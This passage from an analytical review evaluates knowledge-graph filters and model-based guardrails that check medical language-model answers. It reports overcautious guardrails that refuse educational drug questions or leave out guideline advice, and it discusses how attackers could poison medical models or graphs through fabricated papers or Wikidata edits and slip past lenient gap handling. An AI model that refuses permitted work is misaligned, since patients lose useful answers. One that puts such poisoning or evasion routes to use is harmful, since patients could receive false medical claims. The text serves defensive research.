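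For the text check, three small medical language models vote on whether the passages support a claim, contradict it or do neither. The team trained them to imitate GPT-4.1. They agreed with it on 87.4% of verdicts, but their F1 score for "contradict" was only 41.3%, because contradictions were rare in the training data. GPT-4.1's own verdicts may also be unreliable, since it and GPT-4o agreed on only 32% of claims when tested on consumer questions from Reddit.

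For each claim, the program ends up with a probability p that the text supports it and a plausibility score s from the graph. It combines them on the scale of log odds, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ converts the result back to a probability:

P = σ[ β·logit(p) + (1 − β)·logit(s) ]

In the paper's example, an answer includes the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness linked to this use of aspirin, so the text check gives the claim a probability of 0.93. The graph gives it 0.05. The combined score is 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26, and the program correctly rejects the claim.

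The graph affects the result only if s is below 0.3 and p is above 0.7, which was true of 12.3% of the claims that the program could link. Otherwise, the result depends only on the text. This rule prevents weak or ambiguous graph scores from affecting the result, but it also means that the graph can't confirm a true claim that the passages fail to support.

The four designs handle missing information as follows:

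| System | A concept isn't in the graph | Both concepts are in the graph, but no direct edge joins them |
|---|---|---|
| New York filter | Probably uses the nearest concept | Rejects a positive claim |
| FAITH | Leaves the claim out of the score | Scores the shortest path |
| KGARevion | Keeps the claim | Lets the fine-tuned reviewer decide |
| MedRAGChecker | Relies on the text | Estimates plausibility by other means, then applies the gate |

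Ji and colleagues compared two references, DRKG and BioPortal. DRKG, a graph for finding new uses for existing drugs, has about 97,000 concepts and 5.8 million edges, and it covered 62.7% of the concept pairs in the claims. BioPortal, a hub that joins many medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The table shows average results for three medical language models' answers to four sets of questions, with the small models as the text checkers. The BioPortal row uses the gate.

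| Evidence | Claims judged supported | Claims judged contradicted | Safety-critical claims judged contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60.8% | 19.9% | 25.8% |
| Text and DRKG | 62.2% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| Text and BioPortal | 64.4% | 15.0% | 22.1% |

Ji and colleagues call the share of contradicted claims the hallucination rate and treat a lower value as better. But they use the graph to check the answers, not to change them. If 20% of the claims were false, a checker that measured a rate of 15% would be worse than one that measured 20%.

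The headline rates are 29.2% for text only, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. These differ from the averages of the detailed results above, although the order is the same. The effect of DRKG was also inconsistent. It cut the share of contradicted claims from 20.7% to 10.4% for one model's answers but raised it from 14.6% to 27.3% for another's.

They attribute the difference between the two references to coverage, arguing that gaps in DRKG led to false contradictions. That is plausible, but the program also scores the two references differently. For DRKG, it starts from the TransE distance d between where the embeddings say the second concept should be and where it is:

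plausibility = σ(−d)

Since a distance can't be negative, this value never exceeds 0.5, even for a perfect match. A separate text-matching score can raise the final score, and the team describes an optional rescaling, but the basic formula can't be used to express confidence that a claim is true. This may explain why the team found that DRKG scores clustered below the gate's threshold, so the gate would have fired indiscriminately. They therefore tested the gate only with BioPortal, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of coverage.

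The BioPortal results also don't match what the gate should do. The gate can only lower the support for a claim, so it should produce fewer "supported" verdicts than text alone and at least as many "contradicted" ones. The table shows more "supported" verdicts and fewer "contradicted" ones. Something else must have changed the verdicts, perhaps the step that converts the combined score into one of three labels. Until someone explains this, the improvement isn't good evidence for the gate.

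Among claims on which the text-only and combined versions disagreed, human annotators agreed with the combined version 69.8% of the time and with the text-only version 63.4% of the time. But these shares should add up to no more than 100%, because two opposite verdicts can't both match the same human label. The sample may have included claims on which the versions agreed.

When the graph changed the verdict, it was right for 72% of 47 claims about side effects and 68% of 63 claims about treatments, but only 51% of 31 claims about genes and diseases. For general lifestyle advice, it made the verdict worse in 23% of 58 cases. The graph seems most useful for claims about drugs, where a false statement can do serious harm.

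BioPortal scoring has the same weakness as FAITH's relation similarity. If the second concept appears among the properties of the first, such as its indications or contraindications, the claim gets a score of 0.9. As Ji and colleagues describe it, this lookup doesn't check which property matched. A drug's contraindication could then count as strong support for the claim that the drug treats the condition.

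The practical results are more encouraging. The small models checked about 180 claims a minute on one graphics processor, at $0.0004 per claim, so an answer with ten claims would take roughly three seconds. They also ran without sending anything to OpenAI. The team inspected 50 sets of claims from the small extraction models and found three that contained a claim the answer hadn't made.

### What an attacker would change

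Zhou and colleagues cite the New York attack as a reason not to rely on language models as judges, but none of the three teams tested a poisoned model. They tested their systems on ordinary errors, which are spread over many subjects. An attacker can target one drug or vaccine, and a checker with a good average score may be weak on that subject.

An attacker could also exploit the lenient treatment of gaps. Suppose a model has learned about bixonimania, the condition that researchers made up. FAITH would set claims about it aside as unverifiable, and KGARevion would keep them, treating their absence from the graph as a gap. MedRAGChecker would rely on the retrieved text, which might include one of the false preprints. The New York filter might be safer, because it would probably match the name to some real condition, fail to find the claimed relation and reject the claim, although for the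 wrong reason.

KGARevion has another weakness if its base model is poisoned, because the same model writes the triples and, after fine-tuning on the graph, reviews them. Fine-tuning might correct a planted falsehood that contradicts the graph, but Su and colleagues had no reason to test this.

Researchers could compare path search fairly with direct lookup by having FAITH score the labelled passages from the New York experiment. They could set its threshold to catch 91.9% of the harmful passages and then count how many harmless ones it flagged.

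## Prototype clinical systems that check or train against medical rules

The New York filter holds a list of true statements and rejects any positive claim that isn't on it. A safety system can instead list what is forbidden, such as "metoprolol, contraindicated in, asthma", and stop an answer only when it matches an entry. The table shows what each approach would do with four claims if matching were perfect.

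| Claim in an answer | List of truths | List of prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Appendectomy treats appendicitis (true, but missing from the list of truths) | Flags it wrongly | Lets it through |
| Metoprolol treats asthma | Flags it | Flags it if the contraindication is listed |
| Vitamin C cures appendicitis | Flags it | Lets it through unless someone thought to forbid it |
| Covid-19 vaccines don't work | Flags it if the positive claim is listed | Lets it through |

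A list of prohibitions lets a danger through when it has a gap, whereas an incomplete list of truths causes a false alarm. The last two claims are a particular problem for prohibitions because the harm comes from the patient giving up a treatment that works. Alber and colleagues planted some falsehoods of this kind.

A mismatched claim is usually absent from both kinds of list, so the New York filter rejects it but a prohibition check accepts it.

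A prohibition list should raise far fewer false alarms. Suppose it catches half of all harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (both numbers are invented). If 7% of answers are harmful, it would flag about 44 of 1,000 answers, 35 of them correctly. The New York filter would flag 589, 64 of them correctly. But the prohibition list would miss 35 harmful answers, compared with six for the New York filter.

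The program will often raise false alarms unless it checks what an answer recommends and not just what it mentions. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical assistant that compares drugs with the patient's condition before it writes documents such as leaflets. In one example, the source text recommends loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, to a patient with a fever, for whom it may be dangerous, so the assistant refuses or adds a warning. When the developers extended this check to all tasks, the overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50, because the assistant refused educational questions and requests to correct misinformation when they mentioned drug names. If a patient asks why loperamide is risky with a fever, the answer has to mention both the drug and the fever.

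Treating the list of dangers as complete is a more serious mistake. *MedRule-KG* (2025) describes a small program that checks a model's verdict on whether two drugs are unsafe together. If the verdict breaks one of three rules, the program changes it to "unsafe" when either of the first two rules applies and to "safe" otherwise. The final verdict always agrees with the rules, but the program could change a correct warning about an unlisted danger to "safe".

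### CORE-Acu

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied a list of prohibitions to acupuncture in *CORE-Acu*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to read a patient's complaint and write a diagnosis, an explanation, a treatment principle and a list of acupoints (where the needles go). Their knowledge graph has 4,628 concepts and 12,500 relations, and encodes more than 1,200 hard constraints from classical texts and modern guidelines.

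Two kinds of relation can stop a prescription. Two acupoints may be incompatible with each other, or an acupoint may be prohibited for a patient's condition. For example, tradition forbids needling LI4 (Hegu), a point on the hand, during pregnancy. If C is the set of the patient's conditions, A the set of proposed acupoints, R the set of unsafe relations and E the set of triples in the graph, the violation set is

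V(C, A) = [(A × R × A) ∩ E] ∪ [(C × R × A) ∩ E]

The first bracket lists every possible conflict between two proposed points and keeps those in the graph. The second does the same for conflicts between a condition and a point. The prescription passes if V is empty.

Suppose a pregnant patient has a headache and the model proposes LI4, GB20 and LR3. The program looks up three pairs of points and six pairs of a condition and a point. If the only match is the rule against LI4 in pregnancy, V contains one triple and the prescription fails. The system then tries to repair it:

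1. A program extracts the patient's conditions from the query.
2. The model writes a prescription.
3. The program reads off the acupoints and computes V.
4. If V is empty, the system releases the prescription. Otherwise, it shows the model the conflict, asks it to change the acupoints involved while keeping the rest, and checks the new version.
5. After five failed attempts, the system withholds the prescription and asks for human confirmation.

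The third step is much easier than claim extraction in the New York filter, because the model has to write a standard code for every acupoint. The first step is less reliable, because if the patient doesn't mention her pregnancy, C doesn't include it and LI4 passes.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 clinical cases that they had kept out of training, and applied the same rules to other models:

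| Model | Cases with a violation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the base model before fine-tuning | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Qwen-Max | 4.1% |
| CORE-Acu without the graph check | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.0% |
| CORE-Acu with the graph check | 0% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the base model. The graph check found violations in the remaining 4%, or 40 cases, and the model repaired all of them without reaching the limit of five attempts.

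The design guaranteed the final zero, because the same graph vetoes and scores prescriptions, and the system withholds any it can't repair. The reported 95% confidence interval, 0% to 0.37%, allows for chance in the choice of cases but not for errors in the graph. The 40 successful repairs are more informative, because they show that the model could find an alternative every time instead of passing the case to a person.

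Every medical term and acupoint in the test cases was in the graph, so the test didn't cover the main weakness of a prohibition list, which is that it may lack a patient's condition. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the graph isn't exhaustive. They don't report whether the 40 flagged prescriptions would have harmed anyone, or whether any of the other 960 were dangerous for reasons outside the rules.

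Obeying the rules doesn't necessarily make a prescription better. Three experienced practitioners reviewed four complex cases and gave GPT-4o's prescriptions 10 out of 10 and CORE-Acu's 8. CORE-Acu did much better on diagnosis and explanation. Four cases are too few to rank the models, but an automatic judge that scored all 1,000 cases also scored another model, GLM-4.6, higher than CORE-Acu on prescriptions.

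In the published examples, the template for telling the model about a conflict lists SJ5 and GB41 as an incompatible pair, but the sample output for a migraine patient and a sample training record both include these two points together in the main treatment. The pair in the template may be a placeholder. If it is a real entry in the graph, the system would reject the treatment in its own sample output.

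Acupuncture is an unusually small and closed domain. The graph has 361 acupoints, which form 64,980 pairs, so a panel of specialists could in principle review them all. A graph with about 14,300 drugs would have over 100 million pairs, before counting doses or diseases. Even in acupuncture, the check misses some dangers. The graph records which points carry a risk from deep needling, but the model's output has no field for needle depth, so the program can't detect whether a needle would go too deep.

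### Using the graph only in training

Another option is to use the graph to train a model to answer more safely, then run the model without the graph. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a graph of 847,392 concepts drawn from UMLS, the drug database DrugBank and other sources.

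For each training question, the model writes eight answers. A program links the medical terms in each answer to the graph, and a neural network trained on the graph helps to score the answer:

s = S_hom × σ(S_path) × (1 − P_int)

S_hom is lower if the advice would push a measure such as blood potassium outside its normal range. S_path reflects how well the graph connects the concepts in the answer, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. P_int is the severity of the worst interaction between any two drugs in the answer.

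Because the parts are multiplied, one serious problem can greatly lower an answer's score. With invented values of 0.98 for S_hom and 0.95 for σ(S_path), an answer with no drug interaction scores 0.93. An interaction of severity 0.8 reduces that to 0.19. This avoids the weakness of FAITH's averaged scores.

The team then trains the model to prefer a higher-scoring answer over a lower-scoring one. They repeat the process five times, each time with new answers from the updated model.

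They compared the trained model with two systems that check answers at run time against fixed rules about contraindications and safe ranges. One lets the model try again up to three times after a failed check, and the other also tells the model what was wrong. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing graph-based training with a run-time filter, although neither rule checker works like the New York filter. The automatic scores come from a synthetic benchmark with a 500-scenario test set, and physicians separately reviewed 100 answers from each of six methods.

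| Method | Safe according to the graph-based scorer | Passed the rule checker | Answers with physiologically impossible statements, according to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training without the graph | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Rule checker with retries | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| Rule checker with feedback | 79.4% | 83.7% | Not measured |
| Graph-based training | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

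The first column of results favours graph-based training, because the scorer used to measure those results also guided the training. The second column favours the run-time systems, because they used the same rule checker to decide when to try again. Graph-based training still came first in that column, but by only 2.7 points. The physicians' ratings are the fairest test, because they didn't know which method had produced each answer. But with only 100 answers per method, the gap between 5.1% and 9.8% could easily be due to chance.

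The second column also shows that 16.3% of the final answers failed the rule checker even with feedback, presumably because three retries weren't enough to repair them. CORE-Acu's perfect repair rate may therefore be largely due to its narrow domain. Withholding the failed answers would have eliminated violations by this measure, but it would have left about one question in six unanswered.

Running the model without the graph saves a lookup on every answer, but then nothing catches the mistakes that training didn't prevent. By the graph-based score, 9.2% of answers were still unsafe, and about 20 of the 500 had moderate to severe violations. Abdullah and colleagues call a run-time check on doubtful answers their most important next step, but they haven't built one.

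This method is also harder to update than a run-time list. A pharmacist can add a newly discovered interaction to the list, and the next answer is checked against it. With this method, the developers have to retrain the scorer and repeat the whole alignment process, which took 42.6 GPU-hours in total for the first version. The team also hasn't tested the method on real clinical records.

### Guardrails built from language models

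Other developers use language models to judge answers without a graph lookup. LingSante MedGuard is a single model that reads an answer in context, labels it safe or unsafe and gives a reason. According to the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), it was trained using seven specialised models, which the finished guardrail doesn't need. One judged risk, and the others covered skills such as checking calculations, applying rules and searching for evidence. Like the New York filter, MedGuard is meant to reject answers when in doubt, so it should label an answer unsafe if missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved.

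The developers tested versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 14,588 answers, arranged in pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question. The tests covered medical safety, legal and professional compliance, and ethics. Averaged over 11 sets, the F1 scores were 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4%. Physicians who checked random samples agreed with at least 96% of the labels in each area.

Despite higher averages, the three versions scored only 58% to 59% on drug interactions and 59% to 63% on contraindications, where random guessing would score about 50%. Training on 16,000 interaction examples evidently wasn't enough to fix this. Larger commercial models also did poorly. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 57.2% on interactions and 66.7% on contraindications.

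Drug interactions suit a lookup because a program with a good database can search for the pair. But the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* compares the guardrail only with other language models, so it doesn't show how a graph filter would do on the same answers. The training examples also share a weakness with prohibition lists. "Safe" meant that the developers' evidence contained no relevant interaction, so a harmful interaction missing from that evidence would be labeled safe.

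*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model first classifies a patient's question by risk and, if necessary, asks about matters such as pregnancy or the severity of symptoms. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions chosen for that risk. Two evaluators score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for hallucination. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it revises the answer up to three times and blocks it if the scores are still too high. The average response takes about 13.8 seconds.

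On 466 adversarial patient questions, the first model's instructions reduced the share of answers with safety violations from 19.7% to 2.8%. Violations remained most common in answers to prescription requests, where the share fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

The full system released 98.7% of its answers on that set, 99.8% on a second set of 450 safety questions and 99.5% on 200 questions from MedHallu, a hallucination benchmark. These figures have the same problem as CORE-Acu's zero, because the system's own evaluators decided which answers were acceptable. The hallucination evaluator isn't especially reliable, with an AUROC of 77% in a separate test on MedHallu, meaning it would score a hallucinated answer as riskier than a true one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. So the 99.5% release rate doesn't mean that 99.5% of the answers were true. The average risk scores for MedHallu also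 differ between the paper's text and its results table.

Some of the improvement comes from leaving information out. In one example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The unguarded model's answer includes that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. This advice agrees with the guidelines that Nasarian and colleagues cite, but CareGuardAI's answer omits it and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. The researchers acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

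The CareGuardAI paper doesn't compare its system with a graph filter. The two approaches could complement each other, since CareGuardAI's screening questions collect the kind of patient information that a prohibition check needs. None of these studies tested that combination or used a deliberately poisoned model.

### Evidence from routine care

None of these teams observed a graph filter screening a language model's answers in routine care, and there are no known reports of such use. A hospital or software company could be using one without publishing the results.

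The closest example is PharmGraph-Auditor, a prescription-checking system described in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026). It stores dose limits and other numerical conditions in tables, and interactions and drug hierarchies in a graph, which avoids forcing a rule such as a maximum daily dose into a simple triple. The developers tested it on real inpatient prescriptions annotated by clinical experts, but this doesn't show how clinicians would respond to its warnings on a ward.

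The Shanghai hospital's prescription checker runs in routine care, but it applies rules to doctors' prescriptions rather than to a language model's answers. *MDIA* cites a 2025 evaluation of a language model in Britain's National Health Service. The model detected every case with a medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9%, mainly because it applied guidelines rigidly, without considering the patient's circumstances.

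## Gaps, errors and planted falsehoods in the graphs themselves

If a knowledge graph lacks a true triple, the New York filter rejects the true statement and accepts its denial, as with appendectomy and appendicitis. If the graph contains a false triple, the filter accepts the false statement and flags a correct denial. How common each error is depends largely on how people build the graph.

### Expert curation and automatic extraction

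In expert curation, specialists read papers and enter the relations by hand. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which covers the effects of chemicals on genes and diseases, contains about 3.8 million relations that curators took directly from papers (Bisliouk, Nosova and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Biomedical Texts and Knowledge Graphs*). Reactome, a database of molecular reactions in the human body, is smaller, with 16,002 reactions that curators drew from 41,373 references (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025, *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*).

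Curation is slow. Curators began UMLS in 1986, but when Yu and colleagues used software to find medical terms in PubMed, only 10.4% of the 6.1 million terms it found were in UMLS. Some of the missing terms were misspellings. In a review of newer methods, *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*, Manda (2025) concludes that traditional curation can't keep pace with the growth of biomedical knowledge.

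The alternative is to have software extract relations from papers. Yu and colleagues started building BIOS this way in January 2021 and released it a year later, at a size comparable to the largest curated graphs. Extraction by software is usually less accurate than curation. In *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs*, all 148 results from three curated databases were correct, compared with 376 of 435 (86%) from SemMedDB, which software compiled from PubMed. But SemMedDB supplied two and a half times as many correct results.

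Curated graphs contain mistakes too. Yu and colleagues reviewed 200 pairs of terms that UMLS lists as different concepts but their software had judged to be the same. The software was right about 193 of them.

### How BIOS gets its relations

To train a program to recognise relations, Yu and colleagues needed far more labelled sentences than experts had produced. They used a shortcut called distant supervision, which takes facts from an existing database and assumes that sentences mentioning both concepts may express them. It worked as follows:

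1. They took 877,000 triples from Wikidata, the general-purpose public graph.
2. For 240,000 of these, they found PubMed sentences in which the two terms were close together, with an average of 42 sentences per triple.
3. They trained a classifier to predict the relation from the sentences. For each relation, training used only the sentence with the highest predicted probability, because many sentences mention a drug and a disease without connecting them.
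4. They ran the classifier on PubMed one sentence at a time and accepted a relation if its probability exceeded 0.5.

BIOS contains 1.1 million triples extracted from PubMed, along with triples taken from Wikidata. About three quarters of the graph came from a third source, the program that sorts terms into types. Those triples are of the form "tumor cell, is a, cell", or the reverse, and are little use for checking medical advice. BIOS therefore records far fewer treatments, side effects and interactions than its total of 7.3 million triples suggests.

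The classifier's accuracy varied between relations:

| Relation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 relations | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Is a | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| May treat | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| May cause | 78.6% | 91.7% |
| Significant drug interaction | 75.0% | 93.8% |

The overall precision is high mainly because the easiest relations are also the most common. The relations that matter most for patients scored lower, and on very few examples. The "may treat" percentages are consistent with 29 correct predictions out of 32, or 58 out of 64. If there were 32, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 76% to 97%.

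These scores measure agreement with Wikidata, since no clinician judged the test triples. The scoring would have counted real treatments missing from Wikidata as errors and accepted Wikidata's own errors as correct. Precision also depends on the proportion of tested pairs that are related, just as the filter's precision depends on the base rate. If unrelated pairs are more common in PubMed than in the test, more of the extracted triples will be wrong.

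If 2.75% of the 416,302 triples in the New York team's reduced graph were false, in line with the overall precision, the graph would contain about 11,400 false statements. Most would never matter, because a false claim passes the filter only if it matches one of them.

A lookup in BIOS can also miss a fact that the graph contains. Yu and colleagues merged names only when their embeddings were very similar. This rule had a precision of 95.3% against UMLS but a recall of 30.9%, so it missed most pairs of synonyms. The program could still connect some of those pairs through a third name, but names that stayed apart became separate concepts. If "may treat" is attached to one of these concepts and the filter matches an answer to the other, the lookup fails.

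### SemMedDB

SemMedDB is much larger than BIOS. The National Library of Medicine's *SemMedDB Database Download* page lists 130,480,195 triples from 37,233,341 PubMed records. The triples come from SemRep, a program that uses hand-written grammatical rules and the UMLS vocabulary.

Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, compared SemRep's output with triples that experts had marked in 500 sentences. They scored it both strictly and leniently, and consider the lenient score the more accurate measure of its performance. They also tested SemRep on a standard set of papers about chemicals that cause diseases. Ming, Zhang and Kilicoglu (2024), in *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, trained a neural network to find relations that SemRep misses, and tested it on most of the same 500 sentences.

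| Program and test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SemRep, strict scoring | 55% | 34% |
| SemRep, lenient scoring | 69% | 42% |
| SemRep, chemicals that cause diseases | 90% | 24% |
| Neural network | 62% | 81% |

The neural network finds nearly twice as many relations as SemRep under lenient scoring, with slightly lower precision. Ming and colleagues estimate that the network could double the size of SemMedDB. When they checked 506 of its new triples by hand, 67% were correct, so about a third of the additions would be wrong.

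SemRep's low recall matters less for a whole graph than for one sentence, because papers repeat important facts. If five sentences state a fact and SemRep has an independent 42% chance of catching it in each, it misses the fact only 7% of the time. But repetition lowers precision once duplicates are merged. If 69 of 100 extractions are correct but cover only 20 facts, and the 31 wrong ones are all different, only 20 of the 51 distinct triples, or 39%, are true.

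The largest group of SemRep's errors, 26.9%, came from recognising terms and matching them to concepts. For example, UMLS lists "influenza" as a name for both the disease and the vaccine, so SemRep needs a special rule to avoid confusing the two. To limit such ambiguity, SemRep uses the 2006 edition of UMLS by default. The National Library of Medicine generated SemMedDB with SemRep's default options, so the database may well lack concepts for many drugs that appeared after 2006.

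Unlike BIOS, SemMedDB can record negative relations. These would help an open-world filter find contradictions, but the experts found only about 30 negative relations among more than 1,300 triples.

### What audits of documentation can show

There seems to be no comparable error rate for PrimeKG, the graph KGARevion uses, but Lee and colleagues found that it covers drugs much better than diseases and symptoms.

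Cortes, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality*, reviewed 16 biomedical graphs, including PrimeKG, against 27 yes-or-no criteria on matters such as access, sources, updates and evaluation. Only RTX-KG2 met all 27. The reviewers counted partial compliance as a "yes" and did not examine the graphs' code or files, so a high score indicates good documentation but does not show that a graph's triples are true.

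RTX-KG2 includes triples from SemMedDB. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)*, written for a US project that connects biomedical databases, describes a processed subset of these triples as suitable for generating hypotheses. A false triple used that way may waste a researcher's time, but in an answer filter it could let a false claim reach a patient.

### Genes instead of treatments

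Alber and colleagues rejected most published graphs because the graphs focused on basic science, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

The version of CTD that Bisliouk and colleagues built has 74,137 concepts: 50,709 genes, 13,773 chemicals, 7,292 diseases and 2,363 biological pathways. None are surgical procedures, so the graph couldn't check any claim about a craniotomy, one of the topics for which the New York team generated false articles. Reactome would be no better. It can confirm that a particular protein modifies a form of vitamin B12, but a patient is unlikely to ask about that.

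Yu and colleagues designed BIOS for diagnosis and treatment. Its first release had about 309,000 concepts for treatments and preventive procedures, 113,000 for diagnostic procedures and 123,000 for signs, symptoms and findings. It had no category for genes, which they planned to add later.

Rejecting the other graphs without testing them seems reasonable for neurosurgery, but less so for medications, where a graph such as PrimeKG might have done fairly well. Combining specialised graphs could also have filled some of the gaps in BIOS.

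### When medicine changes

Even a graph that was perfect when released would become less accurate over time. The table shows how the filter would handle four statements if nobody updated its graph.

| What changed | What the old graph contains | Statement in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator approves an old drug for a new disease | No triple linking them | The drug treats the disease | Flags a correct statement |
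| New trials show that a standard drug doesn't work | "May treat" | The drug treats the disease | Accepts an outdated claim |
| New trials show that a standard drug doesn't work | "May treat" | The drug doesn't treat the disease | Flags a correct warning |
| A journal retracts the only study behind a treatment | "May treat" | The drug treats the disease | Accepts an unsupported claim |

SemMedDB is out of date. Its final update covers PubMed up to 8 May 2024, and the National Library of Medicine stopped maintaining it at the end of that year. By October 2026, a filter that used it would be missing almost two and a half years of research.

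Updating the graph would fix the first row of the table but not necessarily the others. New papers add triples, but PubMed still contains old papers that recommend treatments doctors have since abandoned. The BIOS classifier processes each sentence separately, so a later trial that contradicts an earlier one doesn't remove the earlier triple. *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Extraction and Validation From Scholarly Publications Using Bibliographic Metadata* suggests taking a paper's age, type and status into account. That could help a program rank a recent review above an old letter, though newer papers aren't always right.

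The Reactome graph included reactions that cited retracted papers. Its curators wrote software to compare their references with PubMed's retraction labels and with Retraction Watch, a database of retracted papers. They found 62 retracted papers and judged 51 unusable. Of the 90 reactions affected, they removed 18, revised 66 and left six unchanged. They also revised 108 written descriptions. Before these corrections, a program checking claims against Reactome could have accepted a statement because it matched one of the 18 reactions they later removed.

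Only 18 of 15,591 reactions were affected. Ragueneau and colleagues suggest this is because they select a few authoritative papers for each process and have outside experts check the result, and because they try to base each reaction on at least two independent expert views.

Databases without such safeguards can contain a larger share of retracted articles. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined databases of microRNAs, small molecules that help to regulate genes. In October 2021, the Human MicroRNA Disease Database still included 251 retracted articles among 19,281 (1.3%, about eight times the share in Reactome) and treated their data like any other. The field also had an unusually large number of retractions, 887 in that study, so curation doesn't explain the whole difference.

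Automatic checks depend on complete lists of retractions. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* reports that Retraction Watch listed over 36,000 retractions and PubMed over 13,000, and describes both lists as incomplete. Much of the difference is probably due to papers outside medicine, but Reactome's curators had good reason to use both lists.

Removing a retracted paper may also leave its claims in the graph. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* cites a study of 25 retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben. Of the citations these papers received after retraction, 74% didn't clearly mention the retraction. If a later paper repeats a withdrawn finding as fact, extraction software can take the same triple from that paper, which no journal has retracted.

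### Planted falsehoods

Reuben's papers were not intended to corrupt a graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could do so deliberately with malicious text from a language model. They studied graphs compiled from medical papers, which researchers use to validate discoveries and propose new ones.

The published BIOS method has little protection against planted falsehoods. Its classifier estimates whether a sentence expresses a relation, not whether the relation is true, and one sentence can be enough to add a triple. A graph may therefore be easier to poison than a language model. The New York team's smallest effective attack on a model used 2,000 articles, but a single fabricated paper could in principle add a false triple to a graph.

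For the attack to work, the paper would have to get into PubMed, the software would have to extract the intended relation, the triple would have to pass whatever selection the filter's developers apply, and the hospital would have to install the new version. If all this happened, the filter would confirm the falsehood whenever the model repeated it. The same paper could also end up in the model's training data.

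An attacker could also plant a falsehood through Wikidata, without publishing a paper. Anyone can edit Wikidata, and Yu and colleagues imported 877,000 triples directly from it. A false edit made shortly before the import could get into the graph, just as a well-timed Wikipedia edit could get into training data.

Adding text to the literature can make false claims that a relation exists pass the filter, but it is less useful for spreading denials. An attacker who wants people to believe that a vaccine doesn't work can't plant "does not prevent" in BIOS, because the graph has no such relation. The attacker would have to delete the true triple, which requires access to the database, or plant a different claim, such as a false side effect.

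The available tests of corrupted graphs use false links that are easier to spot than a real attacker's would be. *Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules* (2020) defines a task in which software has to find false triples added to part of a COVID-19 graph, with 3,000 concepts and 376,505 links. The researchers chose these triples at random and checked that none were already in the full graph. Many random links would look odd, whereas an attacker would choose a plausible one, such as a drug paired with a disease that similar drugs treat. Zhou and colleagues also added random false relations to UMLS to test FAITH. Neither experiment used a graph containing the same falsehood that an attacker had taught the model.

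The problem could grow if fabricated research becomes easier to produce, because software that compiles graphs from papers would then have more false papers to process. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) discusses how indirect poisoning of AI systems could industrialise scientific fraud.

### Protecting a graph

Nobody seems to have tested defences against planted triples in a working answer filter. The evidence comes mostly from people who maintain graphs, and it concerns ordinary errors.

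The most basic defence is provenance, a record of where each triple came from. CTD lists the PubMed identifiers of the papers behind every direct relation. For each triple its classifier predicts, BIOS records the source sentence, the document and the classifier version. If a journal retracts a paper, the maintainers can find every triple that depends on it, as Reactome's curators did. A clinician could also see that a claim rests on a single abstract. But provenance doesn't reveal a fabrication that nobody has discovered, and the record is lost when developers share only a graph's embeddings, as Cortes and colleagues warn.

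Another defence is to require that a claim be extracted more than once. *SemaTyP*, a drug-discovery project, dropped every triple that SemRep had extracted only once, which cut the total from 39.1 million to 17.7 million. Such a rule would exclude a claim from a lone fabricated paper, along with many extraction errors. But it would also exclude some genuine discoveries, which often start in a single paper, and it would keep a retracted claim that other papers had repeated.

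Cortes and colleagues found that many graphs take data from the same sources, so two graphs may agree because they imported the same mistake. Requiring two graphs to agree before accepting a triple would also cause more false alarms. The New York filter accepted about 52% of harmless triples, and if a second graph accepted the same share independently, only about 27% would pass both. It might be better to use disagreement between graphs only to choose which triples a person should review, without changing the filter's verdicts.

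Regular, numbered releases let a hospital list what changed between two versions, test its filter on both, and return to the older one if something goes wrong. The jump in nasal-spray flags at the Shanghai hospital shows why this is useful. Yet only nine of the 16 graphs that Cortes and colleagues reviewed had clearly identified stable versions, and only seven had a public system for reporting problems. The National Library of Medicine has deleted four earlier versions of SemMedDB.

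Frequent updates create more opportunities for planted triples to enter the graph. Waiting a few months before accepting triples from new papers would give journals time to retract some of the bad papers, but in the meantime the filter would flag correct statements about recent discoveries.

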